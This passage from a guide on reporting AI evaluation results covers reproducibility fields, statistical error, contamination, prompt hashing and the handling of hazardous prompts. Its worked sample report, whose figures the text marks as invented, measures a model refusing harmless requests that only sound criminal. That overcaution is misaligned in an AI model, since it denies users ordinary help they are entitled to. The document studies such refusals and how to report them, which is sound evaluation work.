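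The *Every Eval Ever* format can store most of the information needed to report a synthetic benchmark result. The evaluator can describe the generator in a field for additional details and record the seed and variant identifiers in an optional file of individual responses. Each run also gets its own identifier, so repeated or conflicting results remain separate records. But few contributors fill in the optional fields. Averaged over the repository's 31 source formats, only 23% of records include a temperature.

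Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of the results they checked were missing at least one basic reproducibility field. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an independent party, the independent parties filled in an average of 16.6% of these fields and the developers filled in none.

*Evaluation Cards* also flags scores that differ by more than 5% between sources. If this means five percentage points, chance alone would often trigger the flag. Suppose two evaluators use the same seeds to generate benchmarks like the one in the worked case, and the shift between generation runs has a standard deviation of 2 points. Their results for the same model would differ by more than 5 points about 19% of the time. If each evaluator drew new seeds but there were no such shift, the results would differ by that much about 44% of the time.

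According to the International Network, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as internal and external validity. Companies can choose whether to sign the code.

### From "the model refuses 30%" to a full report

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the test and the uses it should inform. A full report of the worked case could start with those two statements. The names, dates and counts below are invented.

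> We measured how often model X refuses harmless requests that sound criminal, to help a hardware retailer choose a model for customer support. Model G wrote 200 prompts in one generation run, with four variants for each of 50 seeds. From 14 to 16 September 2026, we sent each prompt five times to version X-0812 through the provider's API, in separate conversations. We set temperature and top-p to 1 and the output limit to 4,096 tokens, and used no system prompt. Model X refused 30% of the time. We counted a response as a refusal if the model declined, if it only redirected the user, or if the provider's filter blocked the request. The 1,000 responses were 285 written refusals, 15 blocks, 40 partial answers and 660 full answers. If partial answers count as refusals, the rate is 34%. If blocks don't count, it is 28.5%. We resent six calls that failed, and every response has a verdict. The standard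 error is 0.8 points for new responses to these prompts, 1.8 points for new variants and responses, and 4.6 points for new seeds, variants and responses. The 95% interval for new seeds is 21% to 39%. Because we ran the generator only once, these standard errors exclude any shift between generation runs. Model X never refused 109 of the prompts, and refused 20 once, 13 twice, 11 three times, 14 four times and 33 all five times. Model J judged the responses. A person checked 100 random responses that it had labelled as refusals and 100 that it had not, and agreed with 94 and 98 of those labels. Corrected for the judge's errors, the refusal rate is 29.6%. The accompanying files contain the seeds, prompts, responses and verdicts with their identifiers, the generator's and judge's instructions, all settings, the filtering record and the code.

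An abstract has room for only one sentence about the refusal rate, such as "Model X refused 30% of the time on 200 generated prompts (95% interval for new seeds: 21% to 39%)."

### Cost

Most of these files already exist by the end of the test. A thousand responses of 500 words take up about three megabytes. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of three widely used evaluation tools into their format. One of these tools is Inspect, which Petri Bloom runs on. Extra generation runs and human labels cost the most. An evaluator who can't afford them can state that they are missing, as the sample report does for generation runs.

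Publishing the files can also save others money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Contamination

Training on published prompts can raise a refusal rate as well as lower it. *SomaliBench Eval* took its English prompts from two widely used public collections, so the models may have learned to refuse those requests or close paraphrases of them. The Somali translations were almost certainly new to the models, so the study acknowledges that part of the gap in refusals between the two languages could reflect familiarity with the English prompts.

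A private generation run can show whether a model has learned the published wordings. But it uses the same seeds, and a model trained on 20 published padlock prompts may also answer new padlock prompts. To detect that, the evaluator has to hold back whole seeds. In the worked case, ten private seeds with 20 responses each would measure the refusal rate with a standard error of about 10 points, so a small private set can reveal only large effects.

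Keeping the test data away from developers altogether gives stronger protection. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on blind data, starting with models that process images as well as text. Prompts sent through a commercial API still reach the provider, so the evaluator should check whether the provider's terms allow it to store the prompts or train on them.

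Hashes let an evaluator commit to private prompts without revealing them. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly. The evaluator publishes the hash before the test, and an auditor who later receives the prompts can recalculate it to confirm that nobody has altered the file. If the evaluator hashes short prompts individually, someone could guess a prompt and check whether its hash matches. Adding a long, secret random string to each prompt before hashing prevents this. A matching hash doesn't prove that the evaluator actually used the prompts in the test.

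### Hazardous prompts and responses

A question about a broken padlock key is safe to publish, but prompts about weapons may contain dangerous details, and a response from a model that failed to refuse may be even more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a national AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such institutes, but argues that a wider pool of reviewers could find more ways to improve the tests.

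An evaluator can often publish the verdicts and identifiers while restricting access to the text. Readers can then recalculate the refusal rate and its errors, and approved researchers can check the judge's labels against the responses. But if the prompts are already public, attackers could use the identifiers to see which ones the model answers. For a commercial model, the evaluator can replace the identifiers with random codes that still show which verdicts share a seed or a prompt. Only the approved researchers would then receive the key.
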